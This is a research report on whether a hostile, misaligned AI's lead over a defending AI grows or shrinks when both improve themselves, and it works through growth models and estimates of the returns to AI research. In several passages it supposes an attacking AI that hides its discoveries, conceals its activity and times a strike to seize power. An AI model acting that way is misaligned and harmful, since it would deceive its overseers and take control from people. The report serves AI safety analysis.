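# Whether the gap between an attacking AI and a defending AI grows or shrinks when both improve themselves

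## What it means for one AI to be ahead of another

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much AI safety research deals with the case in which such a system turns hostile and tries to take power from people. One hope is that other AI systems, ones that still work for people, could stop it. In this report, the attacker is the hostile system, and the defender is the AI that tries to stop it, together with the people who use that AI. Suppose the attacker is some months ahead and both AIs can do AI research, so each can spend its time making itself, or a successor, more capable. The question is whether the attacker's lead then grows or shrinks.

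Ordinary competition could lead to a situation like this. Several companies build AI at nearly the same level, and one is usually slightly ahead. If its system is the misaligned one, any defenders start out behind. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the fictional company OpenBrain enters 2027 with two rivals one month behind it.

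Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A human researcher thinks of a change to a training method, runs an experiment and keeps the change if it helped. An AI that can do this job can help build an AI that does it better, and that AI can then help build the next one. No program has to rewrite itself while it runs, because the loop only requires that research produce a more capable AI, which is also the main thing the next round of research needs. Most technologies lack this loop (a better jet engine does not design jet engines). The loop is why a head start in AI might grow, although the defender has the same loop at a later time.

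### Three measures of a lead

Being "six months ahead" does not imply being "twice as capable", or vice versa. The lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment, expressed in this report as a ratio. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of two rival countries that might agree to pause AI development, also distinguishes these three concepts, but measures the capability gap by subtraction.

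To see why the distinction matters, suppose an attacker has a capability of 8 and a defender has a capability of 4, a level the attacker passed six months ago. Over the next year the attacker speeds up, passing 16 in month 5, 32 in month 9 and 64 in month 11, and reaching 128 in month 12. The defender doubles its capability every four months and ends the year at 32.

| | Today | A year later |
|---|---|---|
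| Attacker's capability | 8 | 128 |
| Defender's capability | 4 | 32 |
| Lag in time | 6 months | 3 months |
| Capability gap (ratio) | 2 | 4 |
| Catch-up time at the defender's pace | 4 months | 8 months |

The attacker is now four times as capable as the defender, up from twice, even though the defender's lag has shrunk from six months to three. The defender would need eight months to make the progress that the attacker made in the last three, so tracking only the lag would give the false impression that the defender is winning.

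Catch-up time equals the lag if the follower moves through the same levels as fast as the leader did, but catching up can easily take longer. In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach a leader that has stopped improving, because most of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and less of that is left to learn as the gap closes.

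Published comparisons of real systems often report the lag, because dates are easy to compare. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of a model that anyone may download from the earliest date on which a proprietary model scored at least as well. By this method, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was 3.4 months behind because its score of 51 matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best proprietary model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but the 3.4-month figure does not reflect that nine-point gap.

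How far one AI is ahead of another also depends on which ability one measures. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of studies, the best downloadable models of early 2026 trailed the best proprietary models by four months on a general index. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A defender that is close behind on average could therefore be much further behind in the skill an attack relies on.

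The word "gap" is also ambiguous, because a ratio and an absolute difference can move in opposite directions. Suppose the attacker's capability rises from 100 to 300 while the defender's rises from 50 to 200. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, but the difference doubles from 50 to 100. This happens whenever the attacker gains more than the defender but not enough to maintain the original ratio. Here the attacker gained 200 and the defender gained 150, but the attacker would have had to gain 300 to stay twice as capable.

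Whether to compare two AIs by the ratio of their capabilities or by the difference depends on what extra capability does. If doubling an AI's capability is like doubling the number of workers, the ratio is the natural choice. If an attack succeeds once the attacker's skill exceeds the defender's by some fixed margin, the difference is more appropriate. A ratio has no meaning on some scales, such as Gan's index, where zero is the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering and the follower starts slightly below zero.

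### Bostrom's frontrunner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem the form in which most later writers took it up. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes the speed at which an AI improves as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement to the system requires. Bostrom concedes that the formula is only qualitative until someone says how to measure its parts, but it does separate two causes of faster progress that people tend to confuse. Progress can speed up because more effort goes in, or because the next improvement is easier to find.

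The effort comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world and the AI itself. At first the AI contributes little. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which it contributes more than everyone else combined. Beyond that point, every gain in capability also adds to the effort. If recalcitrance then stays constant and the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance keeps falling as the AI improves, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example of the second case, a system that had been doubling its capability every 18 months takes 7.5 months for its first doubling after the crossover and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Neither case is a forecast, and in 2014 nobody had measured recalcitrance for an AI at the human level.

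Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to allow complete world domination. He argues that whether the frontrunner gets one depends on how its lead time over the next project compares with the length of the takeoff, the climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the frontrunner will almost certainly have finished before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

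To gauge realistic lags, Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The runner-up was behind by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

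None of these leads gave anyone control of the world, not even the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb. In the discussion below KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, two readers disagreed about whether the monopoly could have done so. One thought the United States could have bombed its way to dominance. The other replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

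In Bostrom's intermediate case, the takeoff lasts one year and the frontrunner has a six-month lead, so the two projects overlap for half of the takeoff. Suppose a project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the frontrunner finishes, its rival is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the frontrunner could then disable its rival and make its lead permanent. He compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens as the one in front crosses the top and starts down the other side.

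The lag in this story stays at six months throughout, but the amount of capability gained in six months changes. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, but he later found that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. His correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), gives the example of two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows.

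Bostrom also points out that followers can copy the frontrunner, which has no one ahead of it to copy. This disadvantage need not grow with the frontrunner's lead, because a project with much older technology may be unable to use the latest methods even if it learns of them. An AI in front might also leak less than a company does, since it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. This matters for a hostile attacker, which would have strong reason to keep its discoveries secret.

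A lead can matter even if it falls well short of enabling world domination. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* applies the idea of a decisive advantage to competition between economies. It defines the advantage as one in which asymmetries widen over time and the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position.

### Christiano's runner-up

The best-known case for the opposite expectation is *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely capable AI first. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one that comes after it. By the time a frontrunner has an extremely capable AI, the others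 should therefore have AIs nearly as good.

According to Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a reader's working notes on the debate, the runners-up in a fight can resist the winner with some success. They also soon reach the winner's current level, though the winner will have advanced further by then. Kokotajlo's (2019) paraphrase of this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* adds that the weaker parties band together against whoever is in front.

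Christiano had made an economic version of the argument in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's reading guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that an AI need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it. Christiano answered that the AI would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that others were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with robbing them.

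The arithmetic is out of date because a billion dollars is now a small budget for a leading AI developer. For a project with a hundred billion dollars, the same reasoning requires a factor of 100, which is far less outlandish. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive lead, especially if they surprised the world, and he later allowed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

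Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, grants in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that a slightly worse AI will come before the better one, perhaps by only two hours, but he denies that its effects must be "almost as powerful". Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of human brains but nowhere near ten percent of the human impact on the world. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to delay a strike until it can hide everything. If thresholds like these are common, a defender could be only slightly behind on any measure and still be unable to respond.

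A simpler difficulty is that the slightly worse AI may not belong to a competitor. It may well do so when progress is gradual. When progress is very fast, it may be last week's version of the attacker, and the competitor's best system may be far weaker. Christiano's premise is true in both cases, but it helps a defender only in the first. Even then, the competitor has to be on the defending side, which a small gap in capability doesn't guarantee.

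### What decides between them

Bostrom and Christiano disagree less about logic than about the values of a few quantities, four of which matter most. One is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power yields. If the returns are greater than one, AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware speeds up, and a leader's software efficiency becomes a growing multiple of that of a rival a fixed time behind. If the returns are less than one, that multiple shrinks.

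Compute share, the proportion of the relevant computing power that each side controls, affects the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. Research requires experiments and many copies of the AI to run them, so a defender with worse software but far more chips might apply more total effort than the attacker. Diffusion is what the follower gains from the leader's discoveries through publication, imitation, leaks or theft. It lowers the resistance the follower meets, since a result is easier to reach once somebody has reached it. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that an invention works can prompt others to develop it independently.

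Improvement also has limits. Bostrom's thousandfold curve cannot continue once the system nears the physical limits of information processing, and software may run out of easy gains long before that. Once an attacker reaches a ceiling, any further progress by the defender narrows the gap. This helps the defender only if the attacker did not win before reaching the ceiling.

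## Two AIs on the same growth curve, some months apart

Suppose the attacker and the defender differ only in when they start. They have equal computing power, neither copies from the other, and the defender repeats the attacker's path after a fixed lag, τ (tau). No real rivals are this well matched, but the case is useful because only the shape of the growth curve can change the gap.

### Why the lag stays the same

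Many models of recursive self-improvement come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every month. If p is 1, an AI twice as good improves twice as fast, so A grows by the same percentage every month, which is exponential growth. If p is 2, an AI twice as good improves four times as fast.

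The speed of improvement depends on the level of A but not on the date, so an AI takes the same time to climb from level 10 to level 20 whether it starts in January or in July. (Formally, the climb takes the integral of dA/(kA^p) from the starting level to the final level, which doesn't depend on the date.) For every value of p, a defender that reaches level 10 six months after the attacker will also reach levels 20 and 1,000 six months after the attacker.

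The lag does not stay constant if k rises with the calendar, for instance because chips get cheaper for everybody. The defender then climbs from level 10 with better chips than the attacker had at that level, so the lag shrinks. This does not help the defender, however, because a rise in k that both sides share makes both improve faster. The two AIs pass through the same pairs of levels as before, but sooner.

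### What a constant lag does to the ratio

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. In the equation above, whether the gap widens depends on p.

The defender is now where the attacker was τ months ago, so the capability gap is the ratio A(t)/A(t − τ). This ratio grows whenever the attacker's percentage growth rate is higher than the defender's. Dividing dA/dt = kA^p by A gives a percentage growth rate of kA^(p−1). If p is above 1, this rate rises with capability, so the attacker grows faster than the defender and the gap grows. The gap shrinks if p is below 1 and stays constant if p is exactly 1.

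If p = 1/2, A grows with the square of time. An attacker six months ahead is then 4 times as capable as the defender one year after the attacker's curve leaves zero, 1.8 times after two years and 1.1 times after ten. For any p below 1 and a lead of τ, the ratio is (t/(t − τ))^(1/(1−p)), which falls toward 1. But the absolute difference keeps growing as long as p is above zero. With A = t² and t in months, it rises from 108 after one year to 1,404 after ten, so the falling ratio does not protect the defender against an attack that needs only a fixed margin.

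At p = 1, the ratio of the attacker's capability to the defender's stays at e^(kτ). If capability doubles every six months, an attacker six months ahead is twice as capable as the defender this year and in every later year.

Above 1, the solution is a hyperbola. It rises without limit as time approaches a finite date t*, at which the curve goes vertical. The ratio is

A(t)/A(t − τ) = (1 + τ/(t* − t))^(1/(p−1))

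and also grows without limit. With p = 2, it simplifies to 1 + τ/(t* − t). The following table uses p = 2 and a six-month lag, with the attacker's capability set to 1 two years before t*.

| Months until t* | Attacker's capability | Defender's capability | Capability gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

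Two years before t*, the defender is only slightly behind. One month before t*, the attacker is seven times as capable, although the defender is growing faster than ever and the lag is still six months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite at t*. The hyperbola is meant to fit only until some limit slows growth, but that could cover a very large range of capabilities.

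The exponent p may be much closer to 1 than to 2, in which case the gap opens slowly. Suppose p is 1.1 and the attacker's current growth rate is one doubling every six months. Then t* is about seven years away, and a defender six months behind faces a ratio of about 2 today, 2.5 in two years, 4.2 in four years and more than 30 in six. For the first year or two, the people on the defender's side could easily mistake this for ordinary exponential growth. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to settle which side of such a borderline a process is on. It should be easier to judge whether the ratio is rising now, because with a fixed lag it rises exactly when the attacker's growth rate is higher than it was six months ago.

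Gan's model of an AI takeoff gives a similar result when one measures the gap by subtraction. The leader climbs from 0 on Gan's index to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. The climb takes 18 months, but the leader needs about 15 of them to get halfway. By Gan's equation, a follower that repeated this path six months late would be 0.10 behind at month 6, 0.20 behind at month 12 and 0.71 behind at month 18. (Gan's own follower also learns from the leader.)

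### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent p combines two effects that the economist Charles Jones separated in a 1995 model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ (delta) is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, reflects duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may try the same idea, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

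With human researchers only, β slows progress down unless the workforce keeps growing. With AI researchers, the workforce grows because the software improves. If C is the computing power that runs them, the amount of research labor is L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

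With C held fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with p = 1 + λ − β.

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.41 because the workforce is larger, and by 0.76 because good ideas are scarcer. The net effect is a 7 percent higher growth rate, so progress accelerates and p is 1.1. If β is 0.6 instead, the growth rate falls by 7 percent with each doubling and p is 0.9, so the ratio between the two AIs' values of A shrinks while the time lag between them stays fixed.

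Economists usually report the returns to research, r = λ/β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write in *Estimating Idea Production* that when A and research input both grow exponentially, r is also the growth rate of A divided by that of research input. With r = 2, research input that doubles every two years would double A every year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only while r stays above 1.

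Since r is above 1 exactly when p is, an estimate of r is enough to predict whether a fixed lag becomes a growing ratio, but not how soon. For example, r is 1.25 both when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4 and when λ is 1 and β is 0.8. But p is 1.1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so at the same current growth rate, the second curve reaches its vertical asymptote in half the time.

One constant exponent may not describe the whole growth curve. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that λ cannot stay constant as the number of AI researchers increases enormously. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. Better tools for dividing up and recombining work raise this limit, but researchers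 must first invent those tools.

If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. In Trammell's least explosive case, automation raises the growth rate once, after which growth is exponential. The gap between attacker and defender would then stop widening but would not narrow, because a fixed lag on an exponential curve produces a constant ratio.

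Tadepalli objects that the formula L = C × A treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. It implies that some number of freshman computer science majors could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress accelerates on its own only if both improve fast enough. Tasks that still need people limit the pace of research even if AI becomes very efficient at the rest, and if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work.

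A few tasks that only humans can do could help the defender by keeping the ratio from widening, even if r for efficiency is above 1. But a ratio of 7 in A means only that the attacker can run seven times as many researchers of a given quality. The attacker might also have researchers of a quality that the defender can't match with any number of copies. Ord calls growth in A a "labour explosion" because it adds researchers without making them better, and treats it as a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

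The assumption of fixed computing power matters too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, and an economy whose rising output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere are enough to make the growth curve vertical within six years. So even if returns in software alone are below 1, the gap may not shrink over several years. Returns below 1 would be more reassuring over a few months, because that is too short for new chip factories to matter.

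### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and finds that it determines whether a curve can go vertical.

If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is finite, however large the gains. A vertical curve requires the generation time to fall toward zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and the whole infinite series is over after four years. Capability must also grow without bound, but the gain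 per generation does not have to increase. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

This result should reassure a defender less than one might expect, because growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is an AI whose monthly growth is 10 percent, then 20 percent, then 30 percent. If the pattern continues, an attacker that starts six months before the defender is 5.8 times as capable when the defender starts and 54 times as capable six months later. This curve has no date t*, but the ratio between the two AIs still grows without limit.

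A lead that stays fixed in months also grows in generations as generations get shorter. A six-month lead is one generation when each generation takes six months, but six generations when each takes one month. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the attacker's first six generations take 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 months, with one month for each generation after that. If the defender follows the same schedule six months later, the attacker is twice as capable as the defender at month 6 and 64 times as capable from month 27 onward.

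| Month | Generations completed by the attacker | Generations completed by the defender | Attacker's lead in generations | Capability gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| 30 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 64 |

The ratio rises from 2 to 64 because more generations fit into the same six months, not because any generation is a bigger improvement than the one before. The gap stops widening once the defender's generations also take one month.

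Long generations help a defender that is close behind. If each generation lasts six months and the defender lags by three, the defender matches the attacker's latest system halfway through each generation, and the two are level for the next three months. An attacker that could choose when to strike would do so in the first three months, while it is ahead. If generations then shrink to one month, the same three-month lag keeps the defender three generations behind at all times.

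Chan and colleagues identify training runs as the most significant slow step because one can currently take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, and more efficient training would also shorten it, but nobody knows how much either approach can help.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the waiting time into the growth equation itself. The model has four parts. The gain a is how strongly a better AI raises the productivity of later research. The closure χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and integration and ends up in a successor. The hardening σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. The delay, d here, is the time before an improvement comes back as better research. (Burtsev writes τ for the delay.) The first three combine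 into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over later cycles, and if R is below 1, its effect dies away. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. If the whole gain gets through without delay, a is Jones's λ, σ is β, and R equals r.

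Burtsev derives the threshold by calculating how a small displacement from a growth path changes over time. An attacker's small lead over a defender on the same path is such a displacement, so the calculation applies to it. The lead grows if R is above 1, but the delay d limits how fast. Even with unlimited research effort, the displacement's growth rate cannot exceed ln R/d, which is a factor of R per cycle. With R at 1.5, a small lead on the logarithmic scale could grow in six months to at most 1.5 times its size if a cycle takes six months, or about 11 times if a cycle takes one month. Burtsev adds that a system can cross the threshold unnoticed, since it may at first look like one that is merely improving quickly.

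Burtsev keeps the lead at six months and varies only the gain. At a gain of 0.5, the climb from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence takes 53 years, and the lead covers about one percent of it. At a gain of 6, the climb takes 2.7 years, and the lead covers almost a fifth. At a gain of 15, the climb takes only 0.45 years, so the attacker would become superintelligent about two weeks before the defender reached general intelligence. No data yet show which gain is realistic, and Burtsev chose the positions of both milestones for illustration.

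### What a ceiling does to the gap

In Burtsev's scenarios, R eventually falls below 1 because the remaining improvements get harder to find, and the attacker slows down first.

In the earlier example with p = 2, if software cannot improve beyond a capability of 24, the attacker reaches that ceiling one month before t* and stalls while the defender keeps improving. The ratio peaks at 7, then falls by 1 each month until it reaches 1 after six months, when the defender hits the same ceiling.

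In absolute terms, the defender does most of its catching up in the last month. Three months after the attacker stalls, the defender's capability is 6, a quarter of the attacker's. After five months it is 12, and one more month takes it to 24. If an attack needs a threefold advantage to succeed, the attacker has one for six months, from two months before it stalls until four months after. Doubling the ceiling would raise the peak ratio from 7 to 13, but the defender would still reach the ceiling exactly six months after the attacker.

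A real ceiling would probably slow the attacker down before stopping it. The usual model subtracts a damping term that starts small and later dominates, as in the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where growth levels off at K. On this curve, the ratio starts close to e^(kτ) and only falls. The ratio can rise before it falls only if the proportional growth rate increases for a time before the ceiling takes effect.

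*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible path with four phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. Automation then shortens the generation time and growth accelerates. In the third phase, the generation time has reached its minimum and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. In the fourth, capability levels off. If the defender trails the attacker by a fixed time, the ratio of the attacker's capability to the defender's would be constant in the first phase, grow in the second, stay at a higher level in the third and fall toward one in the fourth. If AI capability doubles every year in the first phase and grows ten times as fast in the third, an attacker six months ahead would be 1.4 times as capable as the defender in the first phase and 32 times as capable in the third. The third phase could be the most dangerous for the defender, even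 though the ratio has stopped growing.

The defender catches up completely only if both AIs face the same ceiling and the attacker stays there. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, some much less permanent than others. Physical limits would stop both sides, but progress may stall much earlier because neural networks or silicon chips can do no better, training data is missing, or the AI that started the process had some flaw. An attacker could get past one of these earlier ceilings by finding a new approach. Burtsev notes that a breakthrough can set off another round of self-amplifying growth after an earlier one has ended. In the example with p = 2, an attacker that made its breakthrough four months after stalling would still be three times as capable as the defender when it started growing again.

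## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

If one AI trails the other by a fixed amount of time, the capability gap between them grows when r, the returns to research, is above 1 and shrinks when r is below 1.

Nobody can yet directly measure r for AI-run research, because no AI has done all the research behind its own successor. Researchers instead study software that people have improved, and compare how fast it got better with how fast the effort put into it grew.

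### Chess engines and other software

Chess provides the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each change improves its play and log the tests they run. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests to measure research effort, and converted the improvements into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this 2024 work, puts r at about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-eight chance that r is above 1. Research on chess programs may also be a poor guide to research on language models.

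For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They estimated effort from the number of people who published on each topic, and used the single growth rate to narrow down a deliberately vague initial range for r. The central estimates, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists alongside the one for chess, were all above 1. (Forethought is a research organization, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote this paper.)

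| Software | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.8 | Playing strength for a given computing time |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Speed of solving optimization problems |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of experience needed for training |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Speed of solving logic puzzles |

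Each field has only one data point, and the 90 percent range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The vision and reinforcement learning figures also measure the wrong thing, because they are about reducing the compute needed for training, while an attacker can run more AI researchers if its AI needs less compute to run. Still, all five numbers are far above the 0.25 to 0.32 that economists get for the American economy as a whole, so a defender can't assume that software research will slow down the way most research does.

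### From 1.4 to 1.2

In the March 2025 paper, Forethought starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. That figure leaves out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Including either could double it, so Forethought's first best guess is 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because human researchers had more computing power for their experiments every year and an AI that improves only its software would not.

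To illustrate this range, the paper describes an AI that takes over all software research when software is doubling every month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the first takes 30 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

Suppose an attacker reaches this point six months before a defender, and software had been doubling every six months until then, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. If r is 3, the attacker would reach whatever ceiling exists within three months, before the defender had automated anything. If r is 0.7, the gap would grow a lot before eventually shrinking.

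| Months since the attacker automated its research | Capability gap (ratio) if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 1.8 |

For the first six months, only the attacker has automated research. An r below 1 does not protect the defender during that time, and the attacker may not need any longer.

A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models this jump explicitly. It combines r with two other quantities: how much faster software progress becomes once AI takes over the research, and how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) software can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

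| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude before the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Five AI researchers in an earlier survey thought this would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Since software accounts for about half of recent progress, that average corresponds to software progress 10 times as fast.

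The estimate of r again begins with 1.4. Forethought doubles it to 2.8 because better training also makes AIs more capable, and raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware makes available, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. All of these adjustments involve judgment. Without the doubling, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and without the increase from 2.8 to 4 it would be about 0.8.

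The limit on how far software can improve is even less certain. By one common estimate, a person learns everything they know with the equivalent of roughly 10^24 computing operations. If the first AI to automate AI research needs 10^28, software could improve by four orders of magnitude just to match human learning. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between two and six, and add another four to ten because human learning is far from optimal. For example, people spend most of their lives on things unrelated to their jobs, and brains can't copy what they have learned into other brains. The low end of their combined range is a factor of a million, and no software improvement on record comes close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700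 over seven years.

Davidson and Houlden then simulate many random combinations of these values, with computing power held fixed. In about 60 percent of them, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happen within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years of progress do. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

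At the middle values, the initial speed-up matters far more to a defender than whether r is above 1. Software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over the research, but then accelerates by less than another third, because r falls as software improves and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. An attacker six months ahead would make about two years' worth of ordinary AI progress before the defender automated its own research, compared with half a year's worth from the same lead before automation. The ceiling would come too late to help the defender, because even the nearest one is at least 18 months away at this pace.

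The jump would be smaller if AI took over research gradually. In one variant of the model, the speed-up builds over five years, so a defender six months behind would have almost as much help from AI as the attacker. But this variant also starts with higher returns and a more distant ceiling, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32 percent.

### Experiments need computing power

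The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers have to train models to test new ideas. If a million AI researchers share a fixed number of chips, most will spend their time waiting. A company's budget gives a rough idea of how serious this objection is.

OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024. If a company divides its money sensibly, an input's share of spending indicates how strongly output responds to that input. Computing power's share here is 59 percent, or about 75 percent if one counts only research staff, includes their stock compensation and uses a broader measure of research costs. Two thirds is a reasonable middle value, which leaves one third for labor. Research input then grows only with the cube root of the number of researchers, so eight times as many AIs on the same chips do twice as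 much research. Progress therefore accelerates only if r divided by three is still above 1.

After late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold per year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language model software became about three times as efficient each year. With labor weighted at one third and computing power at two thirds, research input also grew about threefold per year, which puts r just below 1. Multiplying r by labor's share gives effective returns of about 0.3. If the five estimates for other software were also divided by three, only the one for satisfiability solvers, originally 3.5, would stay above 1. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 should not be divided by three, because it already includes a similar correction with labor's share set at one half. With a share of one third, it would be 0.8.

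The true limit could be stricter, because this calculation assumes that researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If they can do little without more experiments, progress soon depends on chips alone and does not accelerate, whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labor can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

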